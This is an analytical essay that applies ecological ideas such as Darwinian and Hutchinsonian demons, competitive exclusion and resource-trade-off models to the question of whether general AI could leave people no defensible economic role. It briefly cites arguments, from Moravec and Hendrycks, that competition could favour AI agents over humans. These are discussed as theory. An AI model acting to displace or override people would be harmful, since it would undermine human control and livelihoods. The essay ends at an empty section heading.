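# Darwinian demons and whether general AI escapes the trade-offs that let specialists persist

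## Trade-offs, specialists and the argument about AI

In ecology, a trade-off is a constraint by which doing better at one thing means doing worse at another. A fish with a fixed amount of energy for one clutch can lay many small eggs or fewer large ones, but it cannot increase both number and size. Ecologists use trade-offs to explain why there are so many specialists, species that use few resources or do few things, alongside generalists, which use or do many. If doing more things means doing each less well, a specialist can survive by being the best at what it does. It would lose that advantage to an organism free of all such constraints, which ecologists call a Darwinian demon and nobody has found.

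The idea of a Darwinian demon may also apply to artificial intelligence. A general AI model is software that its owner can copy, train further for a particular job, and run on as many machines as the owner can afford. If such a model can do many jobs without doing each much worse, people may be in roughly the same position relative to it as specialists would be relative to the demon, and it is reasonable to ask what work would be left for people.

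### Niches, and two species in a tube

Some trade-offs come from dividing a budget, as with the eggs. Others come from design, as when long, thin leg bones make an animal faster but break more easily. An animal can escape the budget kind by finding more food, which lets it lay both more eggs and larger ones. Ecologists therefore distinguish acquisition, how much of a resource a competitor obtains, from allocation, how it divides that amount among uses.

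A species' niche is what it does for a living and where it does it. Ecologists have argued over the word since Joseph Grinnell first defined it in 1917, according to *Scaling the human niche* (2025). Eugene Odum called the niche an organism's "profession" and the habitat its "address". Grinnell and, later, Charles Elton treated the niche as an opening in the environment that one species or another might fill. G. Evelyn Hutchinson instead made it a property of the organism. In his account, a species has a fundamental niche, which is everything it could use if it had no competitors, and a smaller realized niche, which is the part that competitors leave to it. A new competitor can shrink the realized niche without changing the fundamental one, just as a translator who loses all her clients to a machine can still translate.

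Competitive exclusion is the extreme case, where one competitor disappears because another uses the same limiting resource better. The standard demonstration comes from the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who grew single-celled animals together in tubes. His early experiments, in a broth of boiled oatmeal, gave contradictory results. In one broth, each *Stylonychia* took up the room of about 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser broth with wild bacteria, *Paramecium* had the advantage and *Stylonychia* barely affected it. Gause attributed the contradiction to poor control of the conditions and started again (*The Struggle for Existence*, 1934).

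In the new design, Gause put twenty animals of each species into five cubic centimetres of salt solution and fed them a measured dose of a single kind of bacterium. The bacteria did not multiply there, so he knew how much food there was. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge until the animals sank, drew off the old liquid and poured in fresh. Every other day he also rinsed out the remaining waste. He counted the animals in a tenth of the culture daily and then destroyed the sample, so each species had to keep breeding to maintain its numbers. The experiments ran for 25 days, and three of the 21 tubes held the pair that made the work famous, *Paramecium caudatum* and *Paramecium aurelia*.

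Each species did well alone. When the two were grown together, *P. aurelia* kept growing while *P. caudatum* declined to extinction, according to the summary of Gause's data in Macmillan's textbook figure *Competition for a limiting resource*. *The influence of biologically conditioned media* (Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov, 1934), a companion study of the same pair, found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster and *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better. Each species had an advantage, but in a single uniform tube *P. caudatum*'s faster multiplication did not prevent its extinction.

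*P. caudatum* did survive alongside a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* gives diet as the likely reason. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both fed mainly on floating bacteria, whereas *P. bursaria* fed mainly on yeast. Gause expected the same in nature. Where conditions vary, each species has the advantage in a different niche, so close relatives, such as different species of tern, can live side by side.

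Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, put the idea into four words, "complete competitors cannot coexist". The usual reasoning behind it is arithmetic. Suppose one species doubles once in each unit of time and its rival doubles 1.01 times. After time *t*, the slower population relative to the faster one is

$$\frac{2^{t}}{2^{1.01t}} = 2^{-0.01t}$$

times what it was at the start. That is a half after 100 units and about a thousandth after 1,000. Any advantage, however slight, seems to be enough if one waits. But *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018), which sets out this calculation, also points to its weak spot: it assumes that both populations go on growing exponentially. Drop that assumption and the better competitor need not take everything. So "a small edge always wins" is a result about particular conditions (one shared limiting resource, one niche,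 an edge that lasts), and anyone who carries it over to AI has to show that the conditions come along too.

### How a general AI model works

The core of a general AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Later rounds reward useful answers and completed tasks. Fine-tuning is further training that suits an existing model to a narrower task, such as reading X-rays or drafting contracts, and it usually takes far less work than the original training. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto chips and feeds in requests. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models.

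Copying an AI model's weights takes almost no resources, whereas each human expert has to be trained separately. Every running copy occupies chips and draws power, but it is still possible to run many at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

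Lo and Zhao treat families of AI models much like biological lineages. The models multiply when companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for compute, capital and attention. This requires only that some models spread more than others, not that any model wants offspring. For now, people make most of the choices about which models spread.

### The argument in three premises

With this vocabulary the argument is short.

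1. Specialists persist because breadth has a cost.
2. AI can be copied, fine-tuned and scaled so that breadth has little or no cost.
3. Nothing else protects the weaker competitor.

Therefore people would have no defensible role.

The argument needs a stronger premise about AI than its wording suggests, because a system that did everything cheaply but badly would displace nobody. The conclusion follows only if the AI is broad, is at least as good for the price as the human specialist in each line of work, and is plentiful enough to meet demand.

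Nobody appears to have published this argument in full. Different writers have made parts of it, and some use their part to reach the opposite conclusion.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) apply the ecologists' reasoning to AI in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that, given finite energy, a system that concentrates on a limited set of tasks will outperform one that spreads the same energy over an unlimited set, because the share for each task then approaches zero. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single learning algorithm is best for every problem. They see people as specialists too. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer program beats him.

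This argument is hard to fault as arithmetic about an infinite list of tasks. But people pay for only a finite list of tasks, and many of those share skills. So even if a general AI cannot be best at every computable task, the claim that it cannot be best at every task in the economy needs separate evidence.

Erik Hoel's essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, first published in 2017, comes closest to bringing the Darwinian demon into the debate about AI. Hoel imagines a "superorganism" fitter in every environment than the fittest creature now living there. It would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that such an organism can be defined but not built, and that the same is true of a superintelligence. A merely decent general AI would lose to specialists that gave up some abilities to perfect others. Hoel therefore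 treats the demon's impossibility as a reason not to worry about superintelligence. Hoel grants that the no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible problems, regardless of how likely they are, and bases the argument on a looser principle instead. In a later note to the essay, Hoel also concedes that single AI agents now do very well across multiple tasks, contrary to what Hoel expected in 2017.

One reply to Hoel, the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, comes close to the premise that AI escapes the trade-offs. It argues that many limits on human thought come from the body, such as the energy a brain burns, the width of the birth canal, and the size below which neurons begin to misfire. Software has none of these limits. It might also switch its modules on and off to suit the job, which would make some trade-offs temporary. The post accepts that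 no mind can optimize everything, but denies that the limit is anywhere near the human level. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) makes a similar claim in passing. It lists what plants, animals and organisms that feed in both ways each give up, then concludes that AI is "not indefinitely hamstrung" by such trade-offs. However, it predicts that a rational superintelligence would seek stability, which is very different from the conclusion about human work.

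The best statement of the disagreement is a reader's comment under Hoel's essay, which points out that the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a boundary where every gain in one ability requires a loss in another, and humans may be nowhere near it. Ecologists would call that boundary a trade-off surface, the set of best combinations of abilities open to competitors under the same constraint. A competitor on the surface must give up skill to gain breadth, but one well inside it can improve at everything at once. So even if trade-offs bind every possible mind, a machine on the surface could still beat people far inside it at their own specialties.

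The remaining claim is that nothing else protects the weaker side. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Joy (2000), *Why the future doesn't need us*, puts it most bluntly. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, he writes, placental mammals from the north took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, and in a completely free market superior robots would do the same to people. He allows an exception because governments tax and real markets are not completely free. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, also expects competition to work against people, as rival corporations and militaries hand human roles to AI agents. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply to Hendrycks, argues that foresighted people choose which AIs spread and may well choose docile ones, as breeders do, but it agrees with him about AIs that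 reproduce without human supervision. Lo and Zhao's model contains another possible protection, which does not depend on the AI's breadth. Selection can favor AI that helps people as long as AI systems need people to restore them after failures and people restore the helpful ones first.

The phrase "Darwinian demon" appears in writing about AI, but with other meanings. Rönn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, uses it for selection pressures that reward short-sighted behavior, such as overfishing or an arms race. In *The selfish machine*, a forum post with nearly the same title as the philosophical paper, "our own Darwinian demons" are the selfish and aggressive traits that people inherit from evolution and project onto machines. Neither use refers to the ecologists' organism without trade-offs, and no published work seems to develop that organism as a model of AI.

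### What a defensible role is

A defensible role is work that people keep at prevailing prices and that pays enough to support them. The second condition is needed because people can keep work that pays too little to live on.

If an AI system does a day's bookkeeping for $5, no employer will pay an equally good human bookkeeper much more than that. She may still find work at that wage, but she cannot live on it if a day's food and shelter cost $40. The discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post, includes the same objection: AI can make human labor nearly worthless without being free, as long as it is plentiful and cheaper than keeping a person alive. Comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a producer who is worse at everything can gain from trade, bears on whether she finds work, but it does not guarantee her any minimum pay.

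Rising prices can do the same damage even if wages do not fall. In Moravec's scenario, robot industries bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people can no longer afford the necessities of life. Moravec's exception is that taxes on robot labor could support people "in high style" without work, perhaps for a long while. That might be a pleasant life, but it would not be a defensible role, because it would depend on whoever controls the taxes continuing to levy them. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, explains the worry with two imaginary AI-run states. One devotes itself to the comfort of its people, who contribute nothing to the economy, and the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. The article recommends that people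 try to stay economically relevant.

The same article expresses hope for "an ecological niche for humans" and notes that bacteria persisted after animals and plants evolved. Ugo Bardi is more confident in *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude. He applies Gause's law directly to AI and people, and accepts that people would lose a straight contest for the same land and energy. But trees and grasses also compete for sunlight, and grass wins above the treeline. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for panels and decent for humans. Space suits machines even better, because a panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square metre without a break, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi concludes that AI would mostly leave Earth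 and that people would keep the temperate and polar regions, with a smaller population and a shortage of minerals.

This forecast depends heavily on cheap access to orbit and on machines having no further use for the land they could take. In Odum's terms, Bardi gives people an address but says little about their profession. They would support themselves largely outside the machines' economy, with "perhaps even" some trade between the two.

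## What a Darwinian demon is

The ecologist Richard Law named the Darwinian demon in *Optimal Life Histories Under Age-Specific Predation* (1979). A life history is an organism's schedule of growing, breeding and dying. Law's demon has the best one imaginable, because it reproduces as soon as it is born, has unlimited offspring and never dies. Zug, Foitzik and Kokko (2025), in *Luck can explain the positive link between fecundity and longevity*, credit the idea, though not the name, to George Williams in 1966.

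Biologists find the demon useful because natural selection favours its traits. All else being equal, an animal that matures sooner, breeds more or survives longer leaves more descendants. But Kokko (2021) points out in *The stagnation paradox* that a Darwinian demon would immediately fill the universe with its copies. Since that has not happened, something must prevent such a creature from evolving, and much of life-history theory is an attempt to work out what. For instance, parents of very large broods have trouble surviving to breed again.

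### What stands in the way

In *Trade-offs (and constraints) in organismal biology*, Garland, Downs and Ives list six causes of trade-offs, including limited resources, as with the fish's eggs, and conflicting functions, as with the leg bones. Muscle has a similar conflict because some fibres contract quickly, others have more stamina, and more of one kind leaves less room for the other.

A trade-off means that two things *cannot* increase together, not just that they never do. Nobody has found a lizard species whose muscles consist mostly of slow, enduring fibres, but Garland and colleagues know of no fundamental reason one could not exist. Perhaps selection has never favoured it. A budget also forces a choice only when it is nearly used up. An animal near the equator that is active only by day has about twelve hours to feed. If it can find enough food in four, it can spend longer foraging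 without giving up anything else it needs to do.

Real trade-offs can also be hard to see. A well-fed animal may breed more and live longer than its neighbours because it has more resources to allocate to everything, but the trade-off still exists. Zug and colleagues compare this to people's spending: expensive cars tend to stand outside expensive houses, though nobody can spend the same euro on both. Comparing well-fed animals with poorly fed ones will therefore not reveal the trade-off. A better test is to make an animal put more resources into one thing and see whether something else suffers.

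Lack of variation is a different kind of obstacle, because selection can only work on the variants that mutation supplies. Leimar (2001), in *Evolutionary Change and Darwinian Demons*, examined how much this matters by imagining a different Darwinian demon, which decides which mutations appear but has no influence over selection afterwards. If only one trait can change, and only in small steps, this demon can do little more than speed evolution up or slow it down, because selection already favours either an increase or a decrease in the trait. With several traits, the demon has much more freedom, because a mutation that helps overall will spread even if it makes some traits worse.

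Leimar's example is a tree that can invest in a larger crown, which makes it more productive, or a taller trunk, which makes it more competitive. With random mutations, the population settles at one particular combination of the two. But the being could start near that combination and lead the population to any other through small steps, each favoured by selection. This is possible because a tree's success depends on how tall its neighbours are, so the traits that selection favours change as the population does. Leimar concludes that such a being could most likely produce any viable form of organism.

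The mutations must still be viable, and choosing them does not create energy or make a long, thin bone hard to break. AI developers are somewhat like Leimar's being because they can choose which changes to try instead of waiting for accidents. Lack of variation therefore probably holds AI back less than it does plants and animals, but developers still have limited chips and electricity.

### Being the best of those present

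Jamie Kneitel and Jonathan Chase described a different demon in *Trade-offs in community ecology* (2004), a review of how competing species coexist. They named it after Hutchinson, whose account of the niche came up earlier. A Hutchinsonian demon is a species that is best at every ecological function in its community and so dominates it. It would beat all its neighbours at taking up nutrients, reaching new ground and surviving predators. David Tilman had imagined a similar species in *Resource Competition and Community Structure* (1982), which he called a "superspecies".

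Law's definition does not mention rivals, so a biologist could in principle check whether an organism meets it by studying that organism alone. The Hutchinsonian demon and the superspecies are defined by rank, so whether a species qualifies depends on which other species are present.

*Tactical moves in a floral dance* (Times Higher Education, 2006) describes a study of heath bedstraw and slender bedstraw that the botanist Arthur Tansley published in 1917. Each species flourished in both acid and alkaline soil when grown alone. When Tansley grew them together, heath bedstraw won in the acid soil and slender bedstraw in the alkaline. To be a Hutchinsonian demon in this two-species community, a bedstraw would only have to win in both soils, and would not have to live for ever or even grow unusually fast.

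Kokko works through an example that makes the same point with numbers. Take a million individuals of an ancestral type and a million of an evolved type, in a place that can hold only two million in all. Suppose that over some period the evolved type does 70 percent better than its rival. At the end there are 1,259,260 of the evolved type and 740,740 of the ancestral type, and the total has not changed. If the same thing happens in every period, the expected number of the ancestral type after *n* periods is

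$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{1 + 1.7^{n}}$$

which falls below one individual after 28 periods. From then on the winners have nobody left to beat, and each of them on average merely replaces itself. Someone who arrived at that point would see a population that was not growing at all, and would have no way of telling from its numbers that it had driven a rival to extinction.

Kokko reports that *E. coli* populations evolved in a long-running laboratory experiment generally outnumber their ancestors when the two compete in one flask. When grown separately, however, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestors, partly because each cell is larger.

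So a competitor can be better at everything than the others present while still having every limit of a real organism. The usual argument, given in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, that the Darwinian demon cannot evolve because trade-offs are universal therefore rules out only Law's demon. A Hutchinsonian demon may face plenty of trade-offs as long as it still outperforms its competitors. (Hoel's superorganism, which would beat every creature on Earth in that creature's own environment, is a Hutchinsonian demon with the whole planet as its community. An AI would need much less than that to take over the paid work that people do.) A competitor may not even need to be best at everything to do harm, as the model in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* suggests for invaders.

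The Hutchinsonian sense is the relevant one for the question about AI. A publisher choosing between a translator and an AI model will compare the quality and price of the translations. Whether the model could multiply without limit matters to that choice only as far as it affects the price.

### Duckweed

Biologists have proposed several real organisms as near-demons, and duckweed, a tiny plant that floats on still water, is a good candidate. Kutschera and Niklas (2014), in *Darwin‐Wallace Demons*, compared yearly growth with body mass across green algae and land plants and found that duckweeds grow faster for their mass than any other flowering plants measured so far. According to *Lemna gibba Clones Show Differences in Phenotypic Responses to the Light Environment*, a single leaf-like frond can easily make 10 to 15 daughters over its life of about a month. The daughters start producing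 their own offspring while still attached to their mother. In good conditions, a population doubles in well under two days.

If one milligram of duckweed kept doubling every two days, it would outweigh the Earth in about seven months, but it runs out of room first. *Darwinian Demons* (Uchmański, Kaliszewicz and Hawro, 2006) describes how duckweed covers the surface of a pond, exhausts the available resources and changes the chemistry of the water, with catastrophic results for whatever lives below.

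Their other near-demon, the freshwater worm *Stylaria lacustris*, multiplies by dividing in two, and it shows how predators can limit a species. In their computer model, with plenty of food and no predators, the worm does best if it divides at only 0.54 milligrams and gives its offspring a tenth of its body. Real worms wait until they weigh about twice as much and then split nearly in half, probably because predators swallow the smallest worms whole but only damage larger ones, which can regrow the missing parts. When the biologists added such a predator to the model, the best strategy almost exactly matched what real worms do, though it produced a smaller population.

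Duckweed comes close to Law's definition on speed, but its fronds die and produce a finite number of offspring. It is much further from being a Hutchinsonian demon, because it cannot grow on a hillside and, even on a pond, one duckweed species need not displace another. Armitage and Jones (2019) found in *Negative frequency-dependent growth underlies the stable coexistence of two cosmopolitan aquatic plants* that two widespread duckweed species coexist because each grows better when it is the rarer one.

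### Queen ants

In most animals, breeding more means dying sooner, but queen ants seem to be an exception. They lay a vast number of eggs and still far outlive their workers. In *Royal Darwinian demons*, Schrempf and colleagues (2017) tested this by making ant queens lay more eggs than they otherwise would. Even a large increase did not shorten the queens' remaining lives, and queens that laid faster generally lived longer. Schrempf and colleagues conclude that such queens, though not immortal, are the nearest thing to a Darwinian demon in the animal kingdom.

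Zug and colleagues think that the trade-off may only be hidden. In their simulation, a queen allocates a share *x* of her resources to eggs and the rest to staying alive, and her *n* workers help to look after her. Her risk of dying at any moment is

$$\mu_Q = \mu_{Q0}\left(1 + a_1 e^{-a_2(1-x)n}\right)$$

where $\mu_{Q0}$ is the risk she runs when perfectly cared for, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ set how much the workers matter. With a fixed number of workers, a larger *x* always means a greater risk of death, so the trade-off is built in. But the risk depends on $(1-x)n$. A queen with 10 workers that allocates half her resources to eggs has the same risk as a queen with 50 workers that allocates nine tenths. Luck is enough to produce the difference. A colony in which few workers happen to die early can acquire more, its queen lays more eggs, and some of those eggs become more workers. Anyone who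 simply compared the queens would conclude that laying eggs was good for them.

This accounts well for the long lives of productive queens. It less obviously explains the experiment by Schrempf and colleagues, which did not rely on comparing lucky queens with unlucky ones. Perhaps the workers made up for the extra effort. Jaimes‐Nino and Oettler (2025), in *The pace and shape of ant ageing*, note that workers alone bear the burden of finding food, building the nest and defending it. There is also some evidence from bumblebees. *Evolution of ageing, costs of reproduction and the fecundity–longevity trade-off* concludes that bumblebee workers do face a trade-off when they reproduce, and asks whether queens only appear to escape it.

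Even if egg-laying involves no trade-off for a queen, she falls short of Law's demon in other ways. Many young queens die while founding colonies, and in some ant species a colony grows for three to eight years before it produces offspring that can breed. Queens also age. Jaimes-Nino, Heinze and colleagues (2022), in *Late-life fitness gains and reproductive death in Cardiocondyla obscurior ants*, followed 99 colonies for the queens' whole lives and found that old queens developed massive pathology while still fertile and soon died. A queen also could not be a Hutchinsonian demon on her own, because it is the colony that competes for food and space. Similarly, an AI system may look free of trade-offs if one leaves out the chips, power stations and people that keep it running.

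### People

The ecologist Jonathan Silvertown has asked whether humans have become the Darwinian demon, even though human life history is very unlike a demon's. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* points out that people spend many years growing, learning and depending on others, and that they start breeding late even for a primate.

The question comes from Silvertown (2005), in *Demons in Eden*, a book about why there are so many kinds of plant. Silvertown's demon combines parts of both definitions, since it leaves more offspring than anything else and populates the whole world, outcompeting other species. The book considers several reasons why no plant has done this. Some meadow plants grow best in wet soil and others in dry. In tropical forests, pests that specialize in one kind of tree hinder its seedlings near the parent, which leaves room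 for other kinds. Chance may also play a part. People have bypassed many of these checks by felling forests and moving plants between continents, and the Times Higher Education review concludes that people now control plant diversity.

That makes people dominant even though they breed slowly, and Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart offered an explanation in *Defining the 'generalist specialist' niche for Pleistocene Homo sapiens* (2018). They argue that the species spread through deserts, rainforests, high mountains and the Arctic, while individual populations became specialists in the place where they lived. A typical generalist, by contrast, gets by in many places without being especially good at living in any of them. Human populations specialized mainly through culture, which works much faster than genetic change.

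Bitter manioc is a root crop that contains cyanide, and people make it edible by leaching and toasting it at length. A cook who skipped some of this work would notice nothing wrong, because smaller amounts of cyanide are too slight to taste but cause serious harm over the years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* argues from this case that traditions can hold knowledge no individual could have worked out alone. Such knowledge helped people vary their diets. *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* reports that Neanderthals got most of their protein from large plant-eaters, whereas comparable groups of *Homo sapiens* in Europe also ate fish and a wider range of smaller animals. The other human species died out while *Homo sapiens* was spreading across the world. That looks like competitive exclusion, although the timing alone does not prove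 it.

Still, people are not a Hutchinsonian demon, because they cannot photosynthesize and rely on plants to do it for them. The breadth that Roberts and Stewart describe also belongs to the species, not to any one person. Someone who has spent thirty years learning to hunt seals cannot walk into a rainforest and live off it, so becoming skilled in one place still leaves a person ignorant of others. Copies of one AI model, each fine-tuned for a different job, might divide the work in much the same way.

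### A checklist for AI

To be a Darwinian demon in Law's sense, an AI system would need all of the following:

- Every new copy can work, and can be copied again, from the moment it exists.
- Nothing limits the number of copies, including chips, electricity and money.
- No copy ever breaks down or goes out of use.

No real system can meet the second condition. To be a Hutchinsonian demon in the economy, an AI system would need these instead:

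- It does each job that people are paid for at least as well, for the price, as the best human specialist, including one who uses other software.
- That price covers everything needed to keep the system running, including any human help.
- It stays ahead when people retrain or change how they work.
- There is enough compute to meet the demand for all these jobs at the same time.

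## When a generalist drives specialists out

To meet the checklist, an AI system would have to match the best human specialist at every job. Competitive exclusion can require much less. A generalist can drive every specialist extinct even if it is worse than each one at that specialist's own job. A simple model of microbes in a tank lets us calculate how much worse it can be.

### Splitting a fixed budget

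Some marine ecosystems hold a hundred or more species of plankton competing for only a handful of nutrients. This is hard to reconcile with the competitive exclusion principle, which in simple models allows no more species than nutrients. *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem* (Posfai, Taillefumier and Wingreen, 2017) examines whether trade-offs could explain this diversity.

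In their model, microbes live in well-stirred water into which nutrients flow at a steady rate. To use a nutrient, a microbe needs the right enzymes, the proteins that take it in and process it, and it can make only so many enzymes in total. A species is simply one way of dividing that budget. If $\alpha_{\sigma i}$ is the amount of enzyme that species $\sigma$ allocates to nutrient $i$, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_{\sigma i} = E$$

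and the budget $E$ is the same for every species.

Nutrient $i$ arrives at rate $s_i$, and the microbes use it up as fast as it comes. The more enzyme the whole community has for that nutrient, the less each unit of enzyme gets. One unit gets

$$r_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_\sigma n_\sigma \alpha_{\sigma i}}$$

where $n_\sigma$ is the number of microbes of species $\sigma$. A microbe's growth is the sum of what all its enzymes bring in. Microbes die at rate $\delta$, so the population changes at the rate

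$$\frac{dn_\sigma}{dt} = \left(\sum_i \alpha_{\sigma i}\, r_i - \delta\right) n_\sigma$$

A species grows when its members take in more food than they need to make up for deaths, and shrinks when they take in less. The microbes eat all the food, so the total population always settles at $S/\delta$, where $S$ is the total supply. As in Kokko's example, a better competitor changes which species the individuals belong to but not how many there are.

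Now suppose that nutrient 1 is plentiful. Species with a lot of enzyme for it multiply and use more of it, so each unit of that enzyme takes up less. This continues until a unit of enzyme adds the same amount to growth whichever nutrient it is for. How a species divides its enzyme between the nutrients then makes no difference, because every species has $E$ units in total and every unit adds the same amount. Every species exactly replaces itself, so any number of species can live on two nutrients.

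The species can coexist only if, between them, they can use the nutrients in the proportions in which they arrive. Three species that allocate 20, 50 and 90 percent of their enzyme to nutrient 1, and the rest to nutrient 2, all survive if nutrient 1 makes up 60 percent of the supply. If it makes up 95 percent, no mixture of the three can use that much of it, so enzyme for nutrient 1 keeps yielding more than enzyme for nutrient 2, and only the 90 percent species survives. With more nutrients, the supply has to lie inside the "convex hull" of the strategies, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. In one simulation by Posfai and colleagues, all but one species of a crowded community died out. When they reran it with one extra species whose strategy widened the hull, every species survived.

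This coexistence requires exactly equal enzyme budgets. Suppose the two nutrients arrive in equal amounts and one generalist has 1 percent more enzyme than every other species, split evenly between the nutrients. Once this generalist fills the tank, each unit of enzyme takes in only 1/1.01 of the nutrients an ordinary species needs per unit to replace itself. The population of every ordinary species, whether generalist or specialist, then shrinks by about 1 percent per average lifetime and halves every 70 lifetimes. Posfai and colleagues found that unequal budgets reduce diversity in the version of their model without chance events. Unequal death rates do the same.

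In another version of the model, births and deaths happen at random and new species keep arriving. The community then tolerates some inequality, up to a threshold roughly proportional to $\log(S)/S$, where $S$ is now the number of individuals. This threshold is about 3,300 times smaller for a million individuals than for a hundred, so larger communities tolerate far less inequality.

*Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (Erez, Lopez and colleagues, 2019) models microbes fed in batches instead of continuously. In one set of simulations, species' budgets varied with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and each batch began with 1,008 cells, about 5 percent of them newcomers from a pool of 21 strategies. When the batches of food were small, the newcomers kept the community diverse. As the batches grew, the species with the largest budget came to dominate,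 because its advantage had more time to compound before the food ran out.

### How much better a specialist has to be

If two nutrients each arrive at rate 1 and the death rate is 1, the tank holds a population of 2 (in millions, say). If all are generalists with abilities (½, ½), they have one unit of enzyme in total for each nutrient, and that unit takes in the nutrient at rate 1. A rare specialist with abilities (1, 0) therefore takes in nutrient at rate 1 and dies at rate 1, so it exactly replaces itself.

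If a demon with abilities (1, 1) replaces the generalist, the specialist dies out. The demon has twice the generalist's budget and is as good at using each nutrient as a species that uses only that nutrient. The tank still holds a population of 2, but there are now two units of enzyme for each nutrient, so each unit takes in only ½. The specialist therefore takes in ½ but still dies at rate 1. The demon is no better than the specialist at using nutrient 1, but it survives because it also uses nutrient 2.

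A specialist with abilities (*a*, 0) takes in *a*/2, so it can invade only if *a* exceeds 2. A specialist with an ability of 1.5 dies out, even though it is 50 percent better than the demon at taking in its one nutrient.

The threshold depends on how much of the supply the specialist's nutrient makes up. If that share is $q$, the specialist needs

$$a > \frac{1}{q}$$

With shares of 75 and 25 percent, a specialist on the main nutrient needs an ability above 4/3 to persist, and a specialist on the minor one needs more than 4. The minor nutrient's specialist needs more because the number of demons depends on all the food in the tank. A large population living mostly on the main nutrient also eats the minor one and leaves very little of it.

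The same arithmetic shows how much worse than the specialists a generalist can be and still exclude them. If both specialists have an ability of 1 and the nutrients arrive in equal amounts, a generalist with more than half of each one's ability excludes them both. With ten nutrients, more than a tenth would be enough. So a generalist doesn't have to be a perfect demon to exclude specialists, and a specialist that is better than the generalist can still be excluded if its advantage is too small.

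A specialist that does clear the threshold does not get rid of the demon. With an ability of 3, it settles at a population of 0.5 and leaves the demon with 1.5. However good it becomes, the demon still has nutrient 2 to itself. But fewer demons means more of nutrient 2 for everyone else, and a specialist on nutrient 2 now needs an ability above 1.5 instead of 2. If one with an ability of 1.6 arrives, the two specialists together drive the demon out. In general, a demon with abilities (1, 1) survives against a pair of specialists with abilities *a* and *b* only if

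$$\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} > 1$$

*A collective phase in resource competition in a highly diverse ecosystem* (2016) describes a closely related case, in which a species that uses both resources may coexist with one of two specialists but not with both. Whether a specialist can persist therefore depends partly on how good the other specialists are.

### The shape of the trade-off

In the model of Posfai and colleagues, a species that allocates half its budget to a nutrient has exactly half a specialist's ability to use it. Real trade-offs may be milder or more severe. A cook who spends half her time on pastry may become nearly as good at it as a full-time pastry cook, but someone who practises the piano half as much as a concert pianist will probably be less than half as good.

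The ecologist Richard Levins showed in the 1960s that this difference largely decides who survives. Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis (2004), in *Evolution Restricts the Coexistence of Specialists and Generalists*, express it with a formula for a species that can live in two habitats:

$$(e_1)^{1/s} + (e_2)^{1/s} = 1$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the species' efficiencies in the two habitats. A complete specialist has an efficiency of 1 in one habitat and 0 in the other. The number $s$ is the strength of the trade-off. If $s$ is 1, the trade-off is the straight line of the enzyme budget. A trade-off is weak if $s$ is less than 1 and strong if $s$ is more than 1. (Many papers call the curves convex and concave instead, but not always the same way round.)

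A species that is equally good in both habitats has an efficiency of $2^{-s}$ in each. With $s$ = ½, that is 0.71, so the generalist loses less than a third of a specialist's efficiency and gains a second habitat. With $s$ = 2, it is only 0.25. In the tank with two equal nutrients, the generalist needed more than half of each specialist's ability to win, so it wins there under any weak trade-off ($s$ < 1) and loses under any strong one ($s$ > 1).

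Caetano, Ispolatov and Doebeli (2021), in *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies*, put a curve of this kind into the model of Posfai and colleagues and let the strategies evolve by small mutations. Their exponent equals $1/s$. With three equally plentiful nutrients and an exponent of 1.1, the population became a generalist and stayed one. With an exponent of 0.9, it split into three specialists, one for each nutrient. The two trade-offs differ surprisingly little. With two nutrients, a generalist would have 53 percent of a specialist's ability on each at an exponent of 1.1, and 46 percent at 0.9.

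Unlimited coexistence appeared only when the exponent was exactly 1, and Caetano and colleagues see no reason why the exponent would take that value in nature. A reviewer whose comments eLife published with *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies* raised a related objection to the original model. No species has an advantage at the balance point, so nothing helps a species recover once it declines, and arbitrarily small differences can drive many species to extinction. Another reviewer pointed out that a curved trade-off amounts to an unequal budget, because a curve that favors generalists has the same effect as giving them more enzyme.

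The rule that weak trade-offs favour generalists also assumes that a little more ability always brings the same gain. Ehrlich, Becks and Gaedke, in *Trait–fitness relationships determine how trade-off shapes affect species coexistence*, give the giraffe's neck as an exception. Below a certain length the neck reaches no leaves, and once it reaches most of them, extra length hardly helps. A generalist can invade even under a slightly strong trade-off if extra ability brings smaller and smaller gains, but specialists can keep it out even under a slightly weak one if the gains keep growing. Something similar probably holds for paid work. Specialists have an advantage if clients will pay far more for the best surgeon than for a good one, and they lack that advantage in work where clients pay only for "good enough".

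### When specialists cannot get in

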